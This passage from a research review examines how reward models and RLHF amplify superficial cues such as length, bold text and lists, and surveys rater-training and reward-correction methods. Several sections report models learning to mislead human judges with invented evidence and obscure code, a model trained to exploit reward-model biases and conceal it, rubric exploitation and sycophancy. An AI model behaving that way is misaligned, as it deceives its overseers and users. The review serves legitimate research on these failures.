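| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

One-round and three-round training used the same number of prompts, about 60,000, so the difference comes from the fresh answers. A reward model can reinforce bold text only when the policy writes some. If the starting model writes five answers to each prompt and uses bold in 0.37% of them, fewer than 2% of prompts produce at least one answer with bold. Once the policy uses bold in 4.2% of its answers, 19% of prompts do. Each round therefore gives the next one more bold text to reward.

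The planted pairs do not fully explain these habits. Zhang and colleagues also list a policy that other researchers had trained from the same starting model, using rounds of DPO and a reward model trained without planted pairs. It used bold in 41.5% of its answers and lists in 48.7%, so it evidently learned the same habits from the ordinary preference data behind that reward model. The policies also won far more AlpacaEval comparisons after training, even with length controlled, which suggests that they became more useful as well as acquiring the formatting. However, some of those wins may be due to formatting, since the judge was a version of GPT-4, which strongly favored bold text and lists in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

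A policy can also learn a cue instead of a skill. Curci and colleagues trained a small OLMo model with DPO on two kinds of preference data for the same prompts. When the answers came from many models and an AI judge ranked them, the model's average score on four tests of truthfulness, mathematics and following instructions rose by 4.8 percentage points. When each pair came from one larger and one smaller model, the average fell by 0.1 points. Yet during training, policies separated preferred from rejected answers better on the second kind of data. A shortcut would produce this result, because the formatting in those pairs often revealed which answer was preferred. But the two datasets also contained different answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of formatting.

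### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Length and bold text are easy to notice, so a developer can correct an excess of either. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied a less visible problem by asking whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard training procedure with a reward model, makes wrong answers harder for people to recognize.

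The researchers used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The reward came either from a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes or from one trained on people's judgments of such arguments. In the second, another small model wrote programs and received a reward if they passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This was meant to imitate how people check code in a hurry.

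The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computing or engineering to judge the models' work, without telling them which answers came from a trained model. Readers had three minutes per question and programmers had ten. The middle columns give the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct:

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training | Change in approval of all answers |
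|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The judges took as much care as before, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. After training, the reading model argued more consistently and made up more believable evidence, including statistics. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and incorrect ones could pass all the tests the judges wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. The model had learned to satisfy an automatic stand-in for human judges, and the same habits worked on real people.

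The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long to read carefully in three minutes, so the judges had to rely heavily on the argument. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, who missed more errors in assertive answers, were in a similar position.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reading model had been at an even greater disadvantage than the judges. During training it received only the first few hundred tokens of each passage, which by GPT-4o's estimate was too little to determine the answer in 86–88% of cases. The reward models received none of the passage. In a rerun of the original set-up, the trained model chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

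Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with rewards based on Arena votes, but gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the passage accounts for most of the improvement.

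Wen and colleagues' reply appears in another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They argue that training software commonly truncates long texts, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check it. Some real labeling does work this way, but the reading experiments then show only what happens when the policy cannot find the right answer and the reward model cannot check it. Under those conditions, the reward model can only reward how convincing an argument is. When both models have the evidence, a correct answer can receive a higher reward than one that is merely convincing.

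Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would still accept more of the retrained model's remaining mistakes. The programming result is more reliable. About 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

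A 2026 experiment with a better reward model had mildly reassuring results. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which is good at identifying right answers even when wrong ones look better. The Llama model's accuracy on factual questions and the confidence of its wording stayed at their starting levels, although confidence rose when the researchers added a length penalty. The run was short, the model was small, and no people judged the answers, so the experiment does not show that larger models avoid becoming more persuasive than accurate.

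### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked high on Arena with answers in a style that voters tend to like. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta's April 5 announcement of the models, advertised the score of 1417 and attributed it to an "experimental chat version". The Maverick that people could download was a different model, and users soon noticed that it behaved differently.

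LMArena responded on April 8 that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena promised to update its policies, added the public version to the site and released more than 2,000 battles for inspection. The experimental model's answers in those battles were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). AI News reported that the public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta told reporters that it often experiments with variants of its models and had optimized this one for conversation. LMArena now states that it ranks only publicly released models with longer-term support.

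Style probably explains part of the gap between the two versions, since the experimental one lost places when LMArena controlled for tone and emoji as well as length and formatting. The rest could reflect real differences in how well the two models converse. Neither company's statement explains how Meta customized the model, so it is unclear whether training with a reward model produced this style. The episode does show that tuning a model to a particular group of judges can greatly improve its place in their ranking.

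### Policies compared with test-takers

A policy gets far more feedback from its scorer than a student does. A student would need about 1,600 scored essays, half of them padded, to detect that padding adds a tenth of a point to her score, if her scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of one point. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, the reward model scored nearly 300,000 answers, which would be enough to detect an effect of less than a hundredth of a point.

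Students can make up some of the difference by pooling what they know, as coaching schools and online forums do with templates. A coach who has seen thousands of results resembles a training algorithm more closely than any single candidate does. But coaches also pass on mistaken beliefs that students can't easily test, whereas training tends to reinforce only the cues that raise the reward.

The comparison between students and models is weakest on intention. A candidate who memorizes 300 words of generic text usually knows that it says nothing about her ability. A policy can be trained without any such knowledge. If high-scoring answers have more bold text, the policy will write more bold text whether or not it represents a judge. To produce something closer to a scheming student, researchers have had to train for it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri,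 Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model deliberately trained to exploit the biases of reward models and conceal that it does so. The policies in Singhal and colleagues' experiments became wordy through ordinary training, much as some students learn to write at length because their teachers always give long essays good marks.

Because models form these habits without any plan to deceive, warnings can't deter them. A testing company can warn candidates that it looks for templates and cancels scores, but developers have to change the rewards or the data. They also have more reason to do so, because a model keeps its habits after training, whereas a student who pads an exam essay can write a concise email the next day. Zhang and colleagues' policies used the extra lists and bold text on AlpacaEval's prompts, which they had not been trained on, and a deployed model would bring the same habits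 to its users.

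## Trials of better labeling

Training a model can turn a slight preference in its labels into a consistent one, so developers have good reason to collect better labels. Testing programs have long tried to improve raters' judgments with rubrics, sample answers, training, hidden checks and separate scores for each criterion. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025) point out in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* that large testing programs employ many experienced, highly trained raters, while AI developers often hire crowdworkers or specialists for short projects. The same methods might therefore help AI developers more. But most of these methods work by making raters agree, so they may not correct mistakes that raters share.

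### Rubrics and sample answers

A rubric for AI answers can set precise rules. In a 2020 project, OpenAI had 15 trained raters score summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage of the important information, and overall quality. Under the accuracy rubric, a summary containing anything absent from the article can score at most 5. The coherence rubric is vaguer, giving a 7 to a summary that is "perfectly clear". Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish compared scores on 371 summaries that at least two people had rated. Agreement was highest for accuracy, with a weighted kappa of 0.50, and lowest for coherence, at 0.31. The limit of 5 may have helped raters agree on accuracy, though accuracy may also be easier to judge with the article at hand.

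This rubric's coverage score rewards a summary for including more of the important information, but no criterion penalizes unnecessary words. A padded summary could get full marks for coherence, accuracy and coverage, and a rater could mark it down only in the score for overall quality.

Raters may learn as much from sample answers as from the written rubric. Davis (2014) had experienced teachers score responses on a language test. In the first session they had some example responses but had not been trained or seen the rubric. Their severity and consistency were already typical of raters on a test in actual use. Training then improved their agreement with one another and with reference scores, while further practice changed little. Davis suggests that the examples alone may have been enough for such teachers to apply the scale.

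If examples teach the standard, they can also teach raters to reward length. The pool of TOEFL essays that Fleckenstein and colleagues used for their experiment shows how easily this could happen. The table gives the share of essays of each length at each score:

| Score from ETS's raters | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 17% | 8% |
| 3 | 34% | 39% | 27% |
| 4 | 6% | 31% | 62% |

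If a program drew its samples from this pool at random, trainees would mostly see short weak essays and long strong ones. ETS recommends more varied samples, which would avoid this. The ETS researcher Isaac Bejar suggested in 2011 that samples of varied length at every score level could reduce the tendency to reward long essays.

Varied sample essays would show trainees that a long essay can be poor, but they can't remove any bonus for length in the scores the experts agreed on. For preference labels, a developer could use pairs in which the correct choice doesn't depend on expert taste, such as an answer and a copy of it padded with repetition.

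### Training and hidden checks

Rater training can be short. Attali (2016), in *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment*, had people with little or no rating experience score 20 essays and told them the correct score after each one. The session was also a test, and 14 trainees who passed went on to score more essays. Their scores had about the same average, spread and reliability as those of 16 experts. Because only people who passed continued, selection may explain the result as much as training does. Either way, a company that hires preference labelers could run a session of 20 examples.

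Raters who match the experts can still be biased. Two studies, Attali's and a 2010 study by the language-testing researcher Khaled Barkaoui, found a slightly stronger link between length and score among experienced raters than among novices. According to Fleckenstein and colleagues, both results were contrary to expectations. The differences were small, and raters who stay in the job may differ from newcomers in other ways, so the studies don't show that experience causes a preference for length, but they make it unlikely that practice alone removes such a preference. A direct test of Bejar's suggestion would randomly assign trainees to samples of varied or typical length and then have them score padded essays.

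Once scoring begins, two example programs that ETS describes check raters with responses that have already been scored, which make up about one in 20 or one in 10 of the total. Supervisors also rescore some of each rater's work. They retrain or remove raters who do badly, and may replace those raters' scores. Every year, one of the programs mixes 2,000 responses from earlier years into the current ones to check whether standards have drifted. If the average new score at any level differs from the old one by more than 0.25 points, the program investigates.

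The same method works for preference labels if the developer chooses the check pairs carefully. Suppose the better answer is longer in 80 of 100 check pairs. A labeler who always picks the longer answer without reading will get 80% right and may pass. If the better answer is longer in only half the pairs, the same labeler will get 50%. Measuring accuracy separately for pairs where the better answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter would also expose a milder preference for length.

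A check that reveals a shared bias can look faulty because most raters fail it. In ETS's example, the program flags any check response on which fewer than 60% of ratings match the official score, and an expert then reviews it. This review is worthwhile because a program that automatically dropped checks that most raters failed would discard the ones that could show its raters were all making the same mistake.

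### What the Rasch model can correct

Agreement statistics cannot establish how much raters err or in what way, as the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* explains. Statistical models of raters can estimate some errors directly. A widely used one is the many-facet Rasch model:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold

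Here P_k is the probability that a rater gives a text the score k on some criterion, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the next lower score. Quality is a property of the text, difficulty of the criterion, and severity of the rater. The threshold is the added difficulty of moving from the lower score to the higher one. Suppose a text's quality is 1.5, the criterion's difficulty is 0.5 and the threshold is 0. For a harsh rater with a severity of 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.5, so the rater chooses the higher of the two scores 62% of the time. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the right-hand side is 1.5, and the rater chooses the higher score 82% of the time.

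The model can estimate severity only if raters score some of the same essays. If each rater scored a separate set, low scores could mean that the rater was harsh or that the essays were weak.

Suppose Ana's and Chloe's essays both deserve a 3, since Chloe only padded Ana's argument. A harsh rater takes one point off every essay, and a lenient rater adds one. Both also give Chloe's essay an extra point for length, which the model can't remove.

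| | Ana | Chloe |
|---|---|---|
| Deserved score | 3 | 3 |
| Harsh rater | 2 | 3 |
| Lenient rater | 4 | 5 |
| After correcting for severity | 3 | 4 |

The lenient rater scores both essays two points higher. If the model assumes that the raters' severities average zero, it moves each rater's scores by one point, giving Ana a 3 and Chloe a 4. This removes the effect of harshness but leaves the length bonus, because the model treats anything that raises all raters' scores for a text as quality. If only the lenient rater had rewarded length, the gap between the raters would have been two points for Ana and three for Chloe. An extra term for how each rater treats long essays could detect that difference, but not the part of a bonus that all the raters share.

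Comparing the essays directly doesn't help. The harsh rater would prefer Chloe's essay by 3 to 2 and the lenient one by 5 to 4. If one point equals one unit of reward and s is the rater's severity, the Bradley–Terry formula gives

P(Chloe preferred to Ana) = σ((3 + 1 − s) − (3 − s)) = σ(1) = 73%

When a rater compares two answers directly, the rater's severity applies to both and cancels out, but a bonus for superficial cues can still favor one of them. Correcting for severity is therefore of little use for preference labels from direct comparisons. It is more useful when raters score AI answers one at a time, as OpenAI's raters did with the summaries.

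Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 of those ratings. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models, human writers and a simple rule that copied an article's first three sentences. Three raters tended to be severe, and three were consistently lenient. One of the severe raters also rarely used the ends of the scale. On raw averages, the best model trained on human feedback came third among the models. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the change to some good models having had unusually harsh raters.

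They call the analysis a proof of concept, and the new ranking calls for some caution. They fitted a separate statistical model for each of the 19 sources because a single model with the source as a factor could not be estimated, so a quality of 1 may not mean the same thing for every source. The correction also doesn't remove tastes that the raters share. Both of the top models were trained on human preference labels, and if the raters liked the same superficial cues as the people who gave those labels, the corrected scores still include the advantage those cues gave the two models.

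### An audit of 12 AI judges

AI judges differ in severity far more than trained people do. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models from four companies each score 977 practice essays three times. The essays were for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B, the only lenient judge, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harshest, averaged 189 below them, a spread of 219 points. Yet all 12 judges' scores correlated with the human scores to a similar degree, between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer could not tell from correlation alone how harsh a judge was.

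The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and little is known about their raters. That affects how harsh each judge looks compared with people, but not the spread between judges. Sunkavalli also tested 11 of the judges on 1,400 ASAP essays, each scored by two trained people. The two people's averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Standard deviations give a fairer comparison, because eleven judges will spread more widely than two people, and by that measure the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much.

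Repeated scoring made the judges more consistent but not accurate. On a measure of consistency where 1 is perfect, nine of the twelve judges reached 0.80 with one scoring and the other three with two. But on three of the four sets of ASAP essays, even the best judge was further from human scores than a second trained person was. Averaging many scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6 would give a stable score about 189 points below the human one. Averaging also wouldn't remove the extra points if a judge rewarded length every time.

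Comparison with human scores helped more. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to estimate each judge's average offset from the human scores, then subtracted it from the judge's other scores. The typical error fell from 191 points to 160. Most of the remaining error came from disagreement about particular essays, which a single offset can't correct. With a pass mark of 600, the correction reduced the share of all essays that one harsh judge wrongly failed from 56% to 10%, but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%.

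A new version of a model can also change the scoring standard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays an average of 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rescoring 20 fixed essays, much like ETS's checks for drift, would have detected four of the five version changes in the study at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, would have required about 100 essays.

Differences in severity between judges matter a lot when a developer scores answers separately and turns the scores into preference labels. If Llama 3.3 70B scored one answer and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored an equally good one, the first could win by about 200 points. The same version of the same judge should score both answers in a pair.

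AI raters can also agree with one another while using a scale badly. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) tested nine language models that rated social media comments for signs of hate speech, mostly on five-step scales. A working scale has thresholds in ascending order, so that "strongly agree" requires a more hateful comment than "agree". For the questions on dehumanization, violence and genocide, the thresholds were generally out of order, although the models agreed well about violence. Some of the five steps evidently did not work as separate levels. Merging steps can repair such a scale, and the creators of the original survey had already reduced these three questions to two options because human raters had not used the five steps properly either.

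### Scoring each criterion separately

Scoring each criterion separately is meant to limit the halo effect, but it does not always make raters agree more. *Rating scale impact on EFL essay marking* (Barkaoui, 2007), a study with four teachers and 24 essays, found that the teachers agreed more when they used a single holistic scale than when they used separate scales. The lower agreement could be worth accepting if the separate scores gave distinct information.

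Scoring each criterion separately helped less than one might hope in *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL CBT Essays* (Lee, Gentile and Kantor, 2008). Raters scored two sets of 465 essays for development, organization, vocabulary, sentence variety, grammar and mechanics. Every score rose with length, with the strongest correlation for development (0.88) and the weakest for mechanics (0.60 in one set and 0.67 in the other). Length also accounted for much of the overlap between criteria. In the first set, the correlation between development and vocabulary scores fell from 0.85 to 0.35 once Lee and colleagues controlled for length. Only 11% to 13% of the test-takers had clearly uneven scores, such as those who wrote long, well-developed essays with many mechanical errors.

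Halo effects specific to individual raters probably explain little of this overlap. If a rater's passing impression of an essay had affected the scores for every criterion, the errors in those scores would have been correlated. Lee and colleagues found almost no such correlation, except between sentence variety and grammar. The overlap must therefore come mainly from things that affected raters in the same way. One is real ability, since people who develop ideas well often have larger vocabularies. Another could be a shared response to length, which these data can't distinguish from ability.

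A developer can separate the criteria more strictly by asking an AI judge for each score in a new call, so that the judge cannot see the scores it has already given. Sunkavalli tested this on 125 of the Brazilian essays with six low-cost judges. The typical correlation between criteria that remained after the Rasch model accounted for essay quality fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This is a substantial reduction in halo for a simple change, though scoring five criteria separately takes five times as many calls. The test was not in the original plan, so it needs repeating.

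This doesn't show that padding would earn half as much, because the judge still sees the whole essay in every call and may reward its length each time. Sunkavalli's measure would also miss a length bonus that all the judges shared, because the bonus would have raised the Rasch model's estimate of the essay's quality. To measure the effect on padding, a researcher would have to give judges essays like Ana's and Chloe's and ask them to score the argument, first in the same call as the other criteria and then in a call of its own.

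### Rubrics as rewards

Scores on separate criteria can also replace an ordinary reward model. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, started from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. They used a Claude model to turn it into a rubric of 329 items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. Their experiments used 89 of the items. A language model scored each answer on every item, and the reward was a weighted sum:

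reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₈₉ × score₈₉

Gaebler and colleagues fitted the starting weights to an AI model's rankings of answers, much as ETS fitted e-rater's weights to human scores. As with e-rater, a developer can inspect the weights and change one that looks wrong. For example, the fitted weights rewarded sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, so the researchers changed the weight to penalize it. They then chose the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and trained a model on those answers. The model became much less likely to change its answers to suit users' opinions, even on topics left out of the training.

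Sycophancy is hard to judge from one answer, because a model may agree with a user who is right. The grader compared each answer with new answers to the same question, asked without the user's opinion. If the substance changed, the original answer counted as sycophantic. This method uses counterfactual pairs in the labeling and does not depend on a labeler noticing flattery.

In another experiment, the preference labels contained a gender bias. Ordinary reward models mostly reproduced it, while the rubric-based reward reproduced much less of it because it could use only the behaviors listed in the rubric to explain the labels.

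A rubric with no item for word count would limit the influence of length but not eliminate it. E-rater had no direct measure of length either, and its scores still rose with length through other features. Suppose an AI grader gives a padded answer 0.1 points too much on each of 20 items, and each item has a weight of 0.2. No single error would look serious, but together they would add 20 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.4, to the answer's score, enough to win 60% of comparisons with an equally good shorter answer. In Gaebler and colleagues' experiments, the same model scored the items and ranked the answers, so a bias toward longer answers could have affected both the scores and the rankings.

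Policies can also learn to satisfy a rubric's items without having the quality those items are meant to measure. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that policies trained on AI-scored rubrics can exploit them. Their method trains a policy on the best of a fixed set of answers, which gives it less opportunity to learn such exploits than reinforcement learning does.

Precise items are the easiest to score consistently, but they are often also the easiest to satisfy superficially. If an item credits essays for considering people who need cars, Ben would get the same credit as a writer who mentions disabled residents in a single sentence. An item for insight could reward Ben for changing his proposal to meet their needs, but scoring it would require the kind of overall judgment that length and fluency can sway. A penalty for repetition would address Chloe's padding more directly,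 if the grader can tell a repeated point from a developed one.

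## Trials of corrections to preference data and reward models

Developers who have a large preference dataset rarely collect it again, but they can correct the data or the reward model they trained on it. Most published corrections target length, the easiest cue to measure.

### Balancing the pairs

One approach balances the preference data by length. Singhal and colleagues grouped preference pairs by the difference in length between the two answers, in steps of 10 tokens. If, for example, there were more pairs in which the winner was 20 tokens longer than pairs in which it was 20 tokens shorter, they dropped pairs at random from the larger group until the two were equal. Always choosing the longer answer is then right only half the time.

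They also tried a second method, random pairing, which adds new pairs. These are the results for the reward models, where the correlation is between reward and length among eight answers to the same prompt:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original pairs | 61.5% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Accuracy, balanced pairs | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Accuracy, random pairing | 62.5% | 72.6% | 80.0% |
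| Correlation, original pairs | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation, balanced pairs | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Correlation, random pairing | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

Balancing lowered accuracy by seven to nine points. Some of that loss is harmless, because the original reward models got some pairs right only by favoring length. But the balanced WebGPT model did worse than the length rule alone, which is right 55.7% of the time. This may be partly due to chance. Lamparth and colleagues report that when Bu and colleagues balanced the same dataset in 2025, accuracy fell by only 3.2 points.

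The best result was on Stack, where a policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote 148 tokens per answer instead of 257 and won 57% of comparisons with the ordinary policy. On RLCD, the policy trained with the balanced model won only 44%, and the correlation between reward and length barely fell. On WebGPT, the training failed. If a reward model learns to reward something that accompanies length, such as detail, its rewards will still rise with length in new answers.

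Balancing also removes credit that longer answers deserve. In Bu and colleagues' tests, it more than doubled the reward model's errors on prompts where people had preferred the longer answer.

### Adding constructed pairs

Random pairing takes the losing answer to one prompt and labels it better than a good answer to a different prompt. If the question is about banning cars, a mediocre essay on that topic should beat an excellent one on school uniforms. The irrelevant answer may be longer and better laid out, so those features no longer guarantee a high reward. The new winners lost their original comparisons and so tend to be shorter, although Singhal and colleagues did not design the method to counter length.

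Random pairing did not reduce accuracy. On WebGPT, the resulting policy won 49% of comparisons with the ordinary one, with answers of 139 tokens instead of 230. On Stack it won 58% with no change in length, and on RLCD it won 44% with longer answers.

RRM, a 2025 method, similarly reshuffles prompts and answers to counter every cue that does not depend on the prompt. Lamparth and colleagues report that it raised a Gemma 2 policy's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 33.5% to 52.5% while shortening its answers. The reward model's score on reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. When Liu and colleagues applied a version of RRM to five other reward models, average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose from 52.5% to 56.8%.

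Reshuffled pairs mainly train a reward model to check whether an answer is relevant. Chloe's padding passes that check because it is about clean air. Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs address padding more directly, but they also trained the model to penalize lists that people wanted.

### Separate outputs for length and quality

Lichang Chen and colleagues gave a reward model two outputs in ODIN, a method published in 2024. During training, the reward is their sum:

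reward = quality output + length output

The reward model has two outputs, one for length and one for quality, and their sum has to predict the preference labels. Extra terms in the training loss push the length output to correlate with length and the quality output not to. The developers then discard the length output and train the policy on the quality output.

Lamparth and colleagues report that ODIN reduced the quality output's correlation with length to near zero and largely preserved accuracy. At equal length, policies trained with ODIN also scored higher than ordinary ones, though each was compared with the starting model, not with the other. Bu and colleagues found no advantage when they rebuilt ODIN on WebGPT. Its policy won 28% of comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 31%, and its answers were shorter, at 206 tokens against 261. They compared the policies after the same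 amount of training, not at equal length, so the two results do not strictly conflict.

Bu and colleagues' own method, ALBM, adds the length output back with a weight that depends on the prompt, to keep credit for length where it is deserved. Longer answers can then earn more reward when the prompt asks for a detailed plan but not when it asks for a date. An AI judge preferred the ALBM policy to the uncorrected one 37% of the time and the uncorrected one 28% of the time. The ALBM policy's answers were 13% shorter. These results come from a single training run.

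### Length terms in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model, so a correction has to go into its formula. Park and colleagues added a length term in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). With r as DPO's implied reward, their method amounts to

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + α × (length of A − length of B))

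This resembles style control on Arena. When labelers choose a longer answer, the α term accounts for part of the choice, so training on that choice changes the policy less. In the ideal case, the result is the same as training on the reward minus α times the length. Each extra 100 tokens then multiplies an answer's probability by e^(−100α/β), which is 0.37 when α is 0.001 and β is 0.1.

The method shortened answers, but on a summarization task with a low β, the win rate fell from about 56% to 45%. Park and colleagues had described this drop as not significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is statistically significant. They also point out that in 11 of 12 settings with the length term, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance in r among answers from the trained policy.

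*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead changes how DPO calculates the probability of an answer. It reports answers 10% to 40% shorter than those of existing methods, with better performance.

### Calibration after training

A developer can also correct the rewards of a finished model. Zeyu Huang and colleagues assume that each reward is the sum of the answer's quality and a bonus that depends only on length. They estimate the bonus by fitting a smooth curve to the rewards of many answers, giving most weight to answers of similar length, and subtract it:

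corrected reward = reward − typical reward for answers of that length

Suppose answers of about 100 words typically get a reward of 1.0 and answers of about 300 words get 1.6. If each answer is compared with the typical reward for its length, a short answer with a reward of 1.5 (0.5 above) beats a long one with 1.8 (0.2 above). This ranking is fair if long and short answers are equally good on average, but wrong if long answers are typically better by 0.4.

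Huang and colleagues' results were favorable. Across 33 reward models, accuracy on RewardBench rose by an average of 2.9 points, and policies trained on the corrected rewards gained 7 to 9.5 points in length-controlled win rate. RM-Bench shows a cost on its easy pairs, where style favors the right answer. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested three corrections on a reward model called FsfairX. The third, CIRM, is their own:

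| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

After calibration, the reward model did 20 points better when the right answer was the plainer one. But it had started to penalize rich style, and its average accuracy did not improve.

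When Lamparth and colleagues tested calibration on five reward models, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across the pooled answers. But among answers to the same prompt, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and three of the models went from favoring longer answers to favoring shorter ones.

For example, suppose a reward model gives every 100-word poem a reward of 1 and every recipe a reward of 2, and the recipes average 300 words. Reward and length correlate strongly overall, although a recipe's length doesn't affect its reward. Calibration still subtracts half a point per 100 words, so the longer of two equally good recipes gets the lower reward. Training and best-of-N selection compare only answers to the same prompt, so the correlation pooled across prompts is the wrong one to remove. When the five calibrated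 models each chose the best of 64 answers, their choices won between 48.2% and 51.2% of length-controlled comparisons with the uncorrected models' choices. Lamparth and colleagues used the method's default settings, and tuning might have helped.

### Edits inside the reward model

A reward model converts an answer into a long list of numbers called the hidden state, h. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get the reward. Three methods from 2026 change the hidden state or the weights.

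*One Bias After Another* removes a single direction from the hidden state. The researchers had a model write concise and verbose correct answers to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 and 477 words. They subtracted the average hidden state of the concise answers from that of the verbose ones and scaled the difference to length 1, which gives a direction p. The edit is

h′ = h − (p · h) p

If p pointed along the first number in the list, the edit would set that number to zero and leave the rest alone.

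The paper also found that several recent reward models penalized verbose correct answers, sometimes preferring concise wrong ones. Their developers had selected training data to remove a preference for length and had apparently overcorrected. The edit reduced both the bias toward long answers and the bias against them. A similar edit reduced a bias against hedged answers, but no single direction was enough to correct sycophancy or a preference for the style of particular language models.

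In Lamparth and colleagues' test with 64 answers per prompt, this method did better than calibration for four of five reward models, winning 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons. It won 46.2% for the fifth. Max Lamparth and Daniel Fein co-wrote both papers, so a test by another group would carry more weight.

CIRM, a method from Shinoda and colleagues, finds the neurons in a reward model whose activity most closely follows one of five cues (length, paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks, or words shared with the prompt) and fixes each at its median value. This affects under 2% of the neurons. It barely changed scores on RM-Bench, but the length-controlled win rate of a Llama policy trained on labels from a smaller corrected reward model rose from 37.5% to 41.9%. The policy's answers were as long as before, so the gain probably didn't come from reduced length bias.

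Liu and colleagues' BiasReducer edits the weights w of the last layer:

w′ = w − λ × (w · c / c · c) × c

Here c is the direction in which hidden states shift as a cue increases, and λ sets the strength of the edit. For each cue, the method picks the λ that changes rewards most without lowering accuracy on ordinary pairs by more than a set limit. Given a new dataset, it estimates which cues affect the rewards and applies only the edits for those cues, without needing labels.

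Average accuracy over five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's hard pairs, and from 33% to 51% on Arena votes that went against style. Both gains are larger than those from the RRM-based training. But in both tests the cue favors the wrong answer, so a reward model that had begun to penalize style would also improve, as the calibrated one did. The limit on lost accuracy provides some protection against that. Liu and colleagues also used one edited reward model for selection and training, and found less verbosity and sycophancy, with about the same judged quality.

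### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested the simplest correction of all, a fixed charge per token:

corrected reward = reward − λ × tokens / 100

The policy was again the small Llama model trained with Skywork-Reward-V2. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers did four runs at each of three penalties:

| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
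|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice (MMLU) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy, open questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

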